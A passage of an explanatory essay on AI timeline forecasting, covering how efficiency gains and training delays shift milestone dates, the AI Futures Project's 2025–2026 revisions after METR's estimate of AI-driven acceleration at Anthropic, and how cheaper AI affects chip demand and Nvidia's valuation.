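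DeepSeek's gain moves the date much less. Only the unexpected part of a gain counts as g, because G already allows for normal improvement. If the cost of training normally falls fourfold a year, V3 was about on trend, so g is about 1 and the date doesn't change. If the cost normally falls only 1.68-fold a year and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost about 1.6 times what it did, even after Amodei's allowance for its lower quality. That makes g about 1.6 and brings the date forward by a little over two months. Using R1's full 27-fold price advantage as g would bring the date forward by 16 months, but this would confuse price with training cost and count expected improvement as unexpected.

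### When growth is uneven

Real forecasts come from many simulated futures with different growth rates, and a one-time gain saves more time in those where growth is slower. The threefold gain saves more than 9 months in a future where effective compute grows fourfold a year, but less than 4 months where it grows 40-fold. It therefore moves the late dates in the distribution earlier by more than it moves the early ones. Growth may also slow over time, as the AI Futures Project expects for both compute and the number of human researchers. If so, the number of months a gain saves depends on the growth rate near the milestone.

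Feedback can increase or reduce how much an efficiency gain brings the forecast date forward. A company with a more efficient method can train a better model now, and that model helps it find the next improvement sooner. But if ideas get harder to find, an early discovery also means the easy ones run out sooner. If the company would have made the same discovery two years later anyway, part of the lead disappears during those two years.

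These effects are small compared with the effect of uncertainty about the growth rate. Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and effective compute must still grow 10,000-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an 80 per cent interval for yearly growth in software efficiency that runs from twofold to 50-fold. The wait is 4.4 years at the low end and 1.7 years at the high end. A forecaster who takes a cheap model as evidence that software has been improving faster than assumed may therefore have reason to change the date by much more than the model's own efficiency would justify.

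### Which gains count

A technique that cuts the cost of running a model, such as TurboQuant, does not necessarily cut the cost of training one. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model generates many attempts during training and a company can run those more cheaply too.

Lower running costs also affect the AI Futures Model's forecast through the feedback from research. The model's definition of an Automated Coder lets the company use up to 5 per cent of its computing power to run AI programmers. If running costs halve, the same chips can run twice as many. But by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, having four times as many programmers working in parallel is worth only about as much as doubling their speed. The programmers also still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Halving running costs should therefore move the date less than halving training costs.

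It also matters which company makes the saving, because the Automated Coder milestone refers to the leading AI company. If a follower spends little to work out what the leader already knows, the leader's effective compute doesn't change. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can use efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, learn from American models' output, and pick up other ideas through hiring and reading. It estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

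A company behind the frontier can achieve a large efficiency gain through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, without bringing any frontier milestone closer. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and took 3 per cent of the compute used to train it, a gain of more than thirtyfold by the usual definition. But distillation requires a larger model that has already been trained, and Epoch AI points out that it doesn't let a company reach abilities beyond those of existing models with the same compute.

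Followers' gains do affect other dates, such as when a mid-sized company, or a small group with bad intentions, will be able to train a model as good as today's best. A cheap training method matters for that date even if the leader has known it for a year. A follower can also discover a method the leader lacks. Once the follower publishes it, the leader can use it in its next training run, and the time saved is ln g / ln G, where g is the method's efficiency gain on the leader's much larger models.

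The size of an efficiency gain can depend greatly on the amount of compute at which it is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and others, compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

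If that is right, C and S aren't independent, because part of the measured growth in software efficiency came from companies using the same few ideas at larger scale. A forecaster who expects growth in chip supply to slow should expect software progress to slow too, and multiplying an unchanged software trend by a lower compute trend gives a date that is too early. The feedback from AI research would also be weaker, because even clever AI researchers would need bigger training runs to get the full benefit of their ideas.

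The evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is a long extrapolation. They didn't cover the later stages of training, and they relied on a published estimate for the effect of better data. Models also kept improving during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Gains may still depend on scale, so it seems safest to distrust efficiency figures from small models, without assuming that gains are always larger at the frontier.

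Finally, companies may change how much they spend. *GATE* includes investment, but the simple formula assumes that physical compute grows at a fixed rate, and news of a cheaper method could raise or lower that rate. Suppose that in the worked example, compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold. A one-time threefold efficiency gain saves 5 months if nothing else changes. If investors conclude that AI needs fewer chips, and compute grows only threefold a year from then on, the whole saving disappears, and a larger cut in investment could delay the milestone. If cheaper AI attracts so many customers that compute grows fivefold a year, the saving rises to between 8 and 9 months.

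How forecasters model the feedback from research can change the date more than an efficiency gain does. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project corrected its earlier model, which had left out diminishing returns to software research and had assumed larger speed-ups from AI before full coding automation than the corrected model does. These corrections alone made the date about two years later at median settings, a shift more than four times as large as the time a threefold efficiency gain saves in the worked example. For now, a revised date may therefore reflect a change in the model more than any progress in AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want independent researchers to test compute-based models as severely as others test climate models.

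### Why a six-week delay costs two or three days

The same calculation can turn a delay into a later date. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Model this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

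If all AI development stopped for six weeks, every later milestone would arrive six weeks late. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a six-week delay means missing a 1.33-fold increase, and a delay of two and a half days means missing an increase of less than 2 per cent.

The effect is so small because Anthropic continues its research while the large run is delayed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the company has not halted its smaller-scale experiments, so its software keeps improving. A run that starts in January can use what the researchers learn in November and December. The next model will be late but will use better methods, and the models after it need not be late.

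Anthropic's main permanent loss is the help that the new model would have given its researchers. Since the August 2026 update, the AI Futures Model has simulated the leading company's training runs explicitly, so a software improvement takes effect only once the company has trained a model with it. Until then, the researchers have to work with the older model. A long delay to one model can still mean only a short delay to the milestone. To take an illustrative figure, if the new model would have made their research 6 per cent faster, six weeks without it would set their research back by two and a half days.

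*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same delay "very substantial". He was comparing it with the lead that one American company has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A six-week delay can take away a good part of that lead even if the milestone arrives on almost the same date. Lifland's estimate covers only the postponed training run. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If that slows its research, the total delay will be longer.

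A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it recurs. Amodei also proposed a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if the leading company kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would postpone the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The waiting period lowers the growth rate because it delays the research help from every new model, whereas the training delay happens only once.

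Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond the best people at virtually all mental work. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, more than twice the length of the wait in both cases. They still consider the effect small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one they are waiting for.

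## How published AI timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its published dates later in December 2025 and earlier in April, August and November 2026, and explained its reasons each time. Forecasters may move a date because they have new data about AI, have changed a parameter (a number they feed into the model, such as the current rate of progress), or have rebuilt the model itself. Rebuilding the model can move a date by years even in a month with no new developments in AI.

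| Published | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | New data and faster assumed progress |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Two more ways of estimating what AC requires |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | New data from METR |

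The last row understates the change, because SAR is a harder milestone than AC.

### The swing of 2025

Early in 2025 many forecasters shortened their timelines because reasoning models had made large gains in mathematics and programming, and nobody knew how far the method would go. Later in the year opinion moved back towards longer timelines, partly because much of the gain turned out to depend on costly extra computation.

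A developer can use more chip time to improve a reasoning model, either by letting it write for longer before it answers or by giving it more practice during training, through reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 per cent of a company's training compute, two tenfold increases would bring it to about as much compute as the whole original training budget. A third would raise the total to about eleven times that budget. Progress from such increases slows once the cheap ones have run out.

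R1 was developed while its training technique was still cheap, as Amodei pointed out in January 2025. Within months, the same technique that persuaded investors that AI had become cheap therefore also gave forecasters a reason to expect slower progress.

Progress on benchmarks had not slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up on several measures around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, though it cautions that performance may not have improved as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. People could accept that result and still lengthen their timelines if they thought companies couldn't afford to sustain that pace.

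Wider expert opinion shifted by 13 years between one survey and the next. The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060. In autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. The second survey also covered more conferences, so part of the shift may reflect who answered. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When AI Impacts asked other researchers in 2023 about automating every occupation, instead of every task, their combined date was 2116.

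### December 2025: a new model

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, ten weeks after R1. Its scenario moved faster than its authors' median forecasts, and the forecasting model they published with it gave a third set of dates. Comparing later forecasts with "the *AI 2027* date" can therefore give very different results, depending on which set is used.

According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than AC. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he had allowed for mistakes in the model that he could not identify. After the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, his median for AC was early 2032. That was a little over three years later than the old model's date, but only about two years later than his own earlier median, or slightly more after allowing for AC being the easier milestone.

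Most of this revision came from corrections to the model, so it is weak evidence of whether AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than the group expected. It shows that Lifland was right to distrust the first model, and he later wrote that his forecast of 2030 looked better than the model's forecast of 2028.

### April 2026: faster progress and a lower bar

Three months later, both forecasters moved their forecasts most of the way back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend than the old version. The group also added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months, and Lifland to 4.5.

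Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a skilled person three years. After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, he also cut this requirement to one year.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. It assumes that the best model can reliably do two-hour tasks, that a working year is 2,000 hours, and that the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Reaching a three-year horizon takes about 11.6 doublings, or 64 months at the old rate and 46 months at Kokotajlo's new one. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 10 doublings, or 40 months at the new rate. The faster trend therefore shortens the forecast by about 17 months, and lowering the required horizon from three years to one shortens it by another 6. The group's actual model gives different totals because it lets the doublings speed up, but the faster trend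 probably accounts for most of the change in that model too.

The change to the doubling time has better evidence behind it than the cut from three years to one. Anyone can check the doubling time against METR's published measurements, but the cut is Kokotajlo's judgement, based on how impressive Opus 4.6 seemed. Lifland did not make the cut, and his median still moved by more than a year and a half, which suggests that the revision did not depend on that judgement.

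The AI Futures Project also mentioned evidence from outside its model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies whom the group respects also still expected AI research to be automated sooner than the group did. The group gave these predictions some weight, though not much, arguing that if nobody inside the companies believed in an early date, that would be good evidence against one.

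### August 2026: more evidence for nearly the same date

The August update moved both medians roughly half a year earlier, which the group called a slight change. Its main purpose was to add coding uplift and revenue to the evidence from time horizons.

The evidence on coding uplift was inconsistent. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. METR's study of software developers had found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo used 2. If he had used 1.2, the simple version of the calculation would have given a date about a year later.

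He also had to choose a growth rate for uplift. The staff surveys, corrected for one unusually strong model, implied that uplift minus 1 doubled every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Using 3.5 months shortens the wait in the simple version from 21 months to 15. Either choice therefore affects the forecast at least as much as the whole August revision did.

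The revenue method has a firmer starting point because companies report their revenue. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that the leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. But forecasters still have to guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

The question the forecasters were answering also changed in August. Until then, they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Since August, their dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They think some of them were already assuming this, so the change probably had little effect on the medians, but it makes earlier and later dates harder to compare.

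The medians do not show how much the forecasters still disagreed. Kokotajlo gave AC a 10 per cent chance by January 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by April 2030. Lifland's 10 per cent date was five months later, but his 90 per cent date was October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029, between the other two. All three thought AC could arrive early, and they differed mostly over how long it might take if it did not.

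### METR's estimate

In its 5 November assessment, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's ratio of 1.9 on the company's benchmark index is higher because it includes unreleased models.

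Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of these could account for how long it had lasted. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more.) METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

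METR also gave reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on other tasks may have been slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models were becoming. METR's staff disagreed about the evidence, and most but not all of those who worked on the project supported the estimate of a doubling.

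Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for finding a lower ratio, 1.4, across all developers' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Which explanation is correct matters because the AI Futures Project's November revision starts from the higher figure.

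The data also allow more than one reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph with separate trends before and after Mythos, a larger kind of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026. A jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits the data quite well. On that reading, part of the year's progress was a one-time gain from moving to a larger model, and forecasters should extrapolate 1.63 instead of 1.9.

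### November 2026: everyone moves to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Of the many kinds of evidence they considered, METR's report influenced them most.

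They concluded from the report that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since progress at 1.9 times the old pace is 0.9 above normal, and 80 per cent of 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold requires researchers' work to speed up by much more. Cotra estimates how much more for a doubling of the pace. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better methods takes both researchers'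 work and chips for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips has not sped up, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she puts the required speed-up at roughly 10 times.

Anthropic staff told the company in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it should not count for much. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

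The forecasters then estimated when SAR would arrive by several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The existing model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
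| A simplified model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress can keep accelerating without more chips | 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model itself. The forecasters kept its August parameters, simulated many futures, and threw out those in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. In half of the remaining futures, SAR arrived by February 2027.

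The problem with this method is that, under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one simulation in 25 had a speed-up of at least 1.7. The surviving simulations are therefore unusual in other ways too. In the typical one, AI had already matched the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. METR's report may mean that the world resembles those rare simulations, or that the model is wrong in a way that affects all of them. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors, but their analysis was preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

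The simpler methods avoid that problem, but nearly all of them use measurements or staff reports from Anthropic. If the company's progress has been unusual, or its index scores recent models too high, most of the dates in the table will be wrong in the same direction.

The higher rate of progress explains only part of the revision. In August, Kokotajlo put his median for SAR at about the end of 2028, 26 months after the November report. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, those 26 months become 14, and SAR arrives at about the end of 2027. Lifland, quoted by Mowshowitz, said his earlier median was around 2030. If he meant the middle of that year, the same calculation gives autumn 2028. These calculations overstate the effect, because the August forecasts already included some help from AI.

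To reach 2027, Lifland also had to believe either that AI was already closer to SAR than he had thought or that progress would keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, whose simplified model appears in the table, concludes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised and is also improving faster, so his timelines are now much shorter. He made only a moderate change to his estimate of whether progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the research.

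Davidson's reason is that the report gives stronger evidence about some parts of the feedback loop than others. It shows that a moderate improvement in AI can greatly increase the amount of research work done. It also shows that progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which is evidence against some economists' argument that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent extra labour from making much difference. But chips could still become the limit later, and some discoveries may only be possible with larger training runs. Davidson describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

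### Cheaper models among the reasons

The group did not cite R1 or any other cheap model as a reason for its April or August revisions. The December revision came mainly from corrections to the forecasting model, and the November one mainly from METR's report. R1 came out more than two months before *AI 2027*, so the forecasters could allow for it from the start. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all appeared between the April and August updates. In the August update, the forecasters discuss how far Chinese models are behind in order to check a prediction in *AI 2027*, but they did not change any dates because of it. That makes sense because the milestones refer to the leading AI company.

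Efficiency was still central to the November revision. METR was confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration, so Anthropic's software efficiency must have been growing faster than before. Customers could not have seen this from prices, because much of the evidence came from unreleased models. Customers did see several price cuts in the same months, but the forecasters did not change any dates in response.

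The April revision was also based on capability. Kokotajlo was impressed by the work Opus 4.6 could do and did not cite its price as a reason. A cheap model could affect the forecasts in the same way if it completed longer tasks than the leading models, but the group's explanations include no such case.

### Replies to the November revision

Anthropic broadly accepted METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending the redactions. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to check.

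Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. By early November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

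In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, but in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building new models had played a large part in the lab's recent gains. The October report does not contradict METR, which studied only Anthropic, but it makes applying Anthropic's rate to the whole field riskier, as METR's lower figure for all developers also suggests. However, only one company has to reach SAR for a forecast to come true, so slower progress at Google would not delay the date if Anthropic kept its pace.

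Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought some people had gone too far. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under 50%", and said that, without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is smaller than it sounds, because two forecasters who gave the same outcome 45 and 55 per cent would nearly agree, even though only one could call it likely.

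He also argued that many people were correcting an old mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, so he asked what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. In his earlier post on the report, he noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project had used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its model Opus 5.5.

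The dates support part of this argument. The AI Futures Project published its August forecast before the Opus 5.5 figure was available, but it could have revised its dates in late September and instead waited until November. A forecaster who had believed Anthropic's figures of 1.5 and then 1.7 would have been only modestly surprised by METR's 1.9. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released those figures. METR's staff had seen the internal data, took no payment from Anthropic, and had not expected a substantial acceleration. They also estimated how much of the speed-up was due to AI, which the forecasters needed to know to judge whether it would continue.

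## How cheaper AI changes what a company is worth

A cheaper model can raise one company's profits and lower another's. To see why, it helps to split the yearly profit in the share-price formula into its parts:

V = Σ [Qₜ × (pₜ − cₜ) − Iₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ

V is the value of the company, and Σ adds up all future years. In year t, the company sells Qₜ units at a price of pₜ each, each unit costs cₜ to supply, and the company invests Iₜ in lasting assets such as data centres. As before, r is the yearly return that investors demand. Analysts call this a discounted cash flow valuation.

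A more efficient way of running AI changes Q, the number of Nvidia chips customers want, and perhaps p, the price they will pay. It doesn't change what it costs Nvidia to make a chip.

A cloud company buys chips and rents them out. If its customers need fewer, it earns less rent, but it can also invest less in new data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If demand falls before construction starts, the company can therefore save a lot of money by not building, but if it falls afterwards, the lost rent comes almost entirely out of profit.

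An efficiency gain lowers a model developer's cost per token. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so even a modest gain is worth a lot to it. But if its rivals have the same method, competition also lowers the price per token, and the profit on each token may end up smaller than before.

A firm that uses AI but doesn't sell it saves money when AI gets cheaper. Suppose it has a profit of $10 million and an AI bill of $2 million. If AI becomes ten times cheaper and the firm uses no more of it, profit rises by 18 per cent, at least until competitors with the same saving cut their prices. Some investors may have reasoned this way in January 2025, when Apple gained more than $100 billion in value on the day Nvidia lost $600 billion, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's great news for the corporate world* (2025).

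### How sensitive the value is

If a company's cash flow grows at a steady rate g, the long sum reduces to

V = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, applied this kind of formula to Nvidia in his November 2025 slides, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*. He assumed that investors demand a return of 9 per cent a year, cash flow grows 4 per cent a year, and Nvidia makes 53 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. To be worth $5 trillion, Nvidia would need revenue of $483 billion a year. If it took five years to reach that steady growth, and paid investors 2 per cent of its value each year in the meantime, it would need $678 billion a year.

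Small changes to these inputs have large effects. Cutting the profit margin from 53 to 40 per cent reduces the value by about a quarter. Lowering long-run growth by one percentage point reduces it by 16 per cent, and raising r by one point reduces it by 17 per cent, as much as Nvidia lost after R1. Investors could therefore have sold at that price without expecting chip sales to collapse. That week, Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) noted that small changes to growth and discount rates could easily take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value.

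### When efficiency increases the demand for chips

Suppose a new method lets each chip do k times as much AI work, and customers receive the whole saving, so that the price of the work falls to 1/k of what it was. How much more they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. If e is constant, they buy kᵉ times as much work. Each piece of work takes 1/k as much computing power, so total use changes by a factor of

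kᵉ / k = kᵉ⁻¹

After a tenfold efficiency gain, the computing power used halves if the elasticity of demand is 0.7, stays the same if it is 1, and doubles if it is 1.3. A tenfold surprise is realistic, because R1's price was roughly ten times lower than Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly trend implied for its release date.

Economists call the additional use the rebound effect. With an elasticity of 0.7, customers buy five times as much AI work as before, so the computing power used falls by 50 per cent instead of the 90 per cent it would have fallen without the extra purchases. With an elasticity above 1, the rebound is larger than the original saving. This is the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, call a rebound smaller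 than the saving partial rebound and a larger one backfire.

The formula depends on three assumptions, each of which can change the answer a great deal. The first is that elasticity stays the same however far the price falls. Hull and Sattath, who study the electricity use of cryptocurrency mining, also consider a straight-line demand curve, along which elasticity shrinks as the price falls. If elasticity on such a line is 1.3 at the starting price, cutting the price to a tenth raises the amount of work bought only 2.2-fold, so the computing power used falls by 78 per cent instead of doubling.

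Elasticity could also be higher than it first appears. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that cheaper tokens shift the demand curve itself, because they make it worthwhile to build more complex agents. A company that used to send a chatbot one question may instead have an agent work through hundreds of steps. A study of how customers respond to small price changes over a few weeks would miss most of this added demand.

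The second assumption is that prices fall by the same factor as efficiency rises. If the price falls d-fold while efficiency rises k-fold, the computing power used changes by a factor of dᵉ/k, where e is the elasticity of demand. For example, if efficiency rises tenfold but developers cut prices only to a third and keep the rest of the saving as profit, the computing power used falls by more than half, even with an elasticity of 1.3.

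The price can also fall by more than efficiency rises. This may fit R1 better, because some of the gap between its price and OpenAI's was probably profit margin. Suppose a tenfold price cut combines a fourfold efficiency gain with a 2.5-fold reduction from thinner margins. With an elasticity of 0.7, computing power used rises by about 25 per cent, whereas it would have halved if efficiency explained the whole cut. A price war between developers is therefore good for chipmakers whenever customers respond to price at all, because they buy more tokens and each token takes as much computing power as before.

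Some evidence suggests that AI developers pass savings on. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets their simple per-token prices as a sign that they care more about growth than short-term profit, and notes that the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell by about 90 per cent in 16 months. But savings can be slow to reach customers because, as Zhu found, the prices of models already on sale hardly change, especially those of closed models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5 per cent for open ones.

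The third assumption is that suppliers have enough chips to meet the extra demand. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2026 that the company would spend $220 billion that year and still be short of capacity. When data centres are full, extra demand raises the rent on each chip and some customers go without. Total use then grows less than the formula predicts, but chip owners earn more per chip.

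### What elasticity estimates show

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticity by comparing what different providers charge for AI models with how many tokens customers buy from them each day. Comparing all the open-weight models in their data gave 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Comparing providers of the same model gave 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between providers gave 1.11. The standard error on the last figure is 0.22, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Even taken at face value, the estimate is therefore compatible with the use of computing power either halving or doubling after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

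The elasticity of the whole market should also be lower than 1.11, because when a customer moves to a cheaper provider of the same model, that provider's sales rise but total use does not. OpenRouter's software can also choose the provider automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They also found that total use on OpenRouter rarely jumped above its trend when a major model came out. But they think the paradox could appear over several years, since firms take time to decide how to use AI.

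Hull and Sattath collected estimates for cloud computing, an older market that sells a similar product. The table applies them, and the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, to a tenfold efficiency gain:

| Market | Elasticity | Computing power used, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, spot and on-demand rentals | About 0.5 | 0.3 times |
| Cloud computing, by type of virtual machine | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.4 to 0.9 times |
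| The same AI model from different providers | 1.11 | 1.3 times |
| Amazon's cloud in 2013 | 1.2 | 1.6 times |

The highest figure comes from the early years of cloud computing, when many firms had not yet tried the technology. It may be a better guide to AI than the later figures, but it is only one estimate.

Growth in AI use can suggest a much higher elasticity. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an analysis by the consulting firm Bain in which token costs halved during 2025 while consumption rose 450 per cent, to 5.5 times its earlier level. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 2.5. But Bain's analysts also credited upgrades to newer models and a rise in tokens per query, and more companies would have adopted AI anyway. If consumption would have quadrupled at constant prices, the elasticity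 was less than 0.5.

Anthropic found in September 2025 that capability seemed to matter more than cost in how businesses used its models, and that the businesses' most common tasks tended to be expensive. This suggests that existing customers' demand is not very sensitive to price, but the finding doesn't cover firms that had not bought AI because it cost too much.

The short-run elasticity of the whole market is therefore probably below 1. The long-run elasticity could be well above 1, and it matters more for share prices because most of the value in a calculation like Damodaran's comes from profits many years away. Investors who agreed about how efficient R1 was could still reasonably disagree about whether it was good or bad for Nvidia.

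### What a price fall implies about beliefs

Investors who are unsure about elasticity can still assign probabilities to different outcomes, and a change in the share price gives a rough idea of how those probabilities have changed. Suppose investors consider only two futures for a chipmaker, a good one and a bad one in which cheap AI reduces demand for its chips. Let L be the difference between the company's value in the two futures, as a fraction of the share price before the news. If the probability of the bad future rises by Δq, the price falls by Δq × L, so

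Δq = price fall / L

If the bad future would halve the company's value, a 17 per cent fall means that investors now consider it 34 percentage points more likely. The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss:

| Value lost in the bad future | Rise in its probability implied by a 17 per cent fall |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 85 points |
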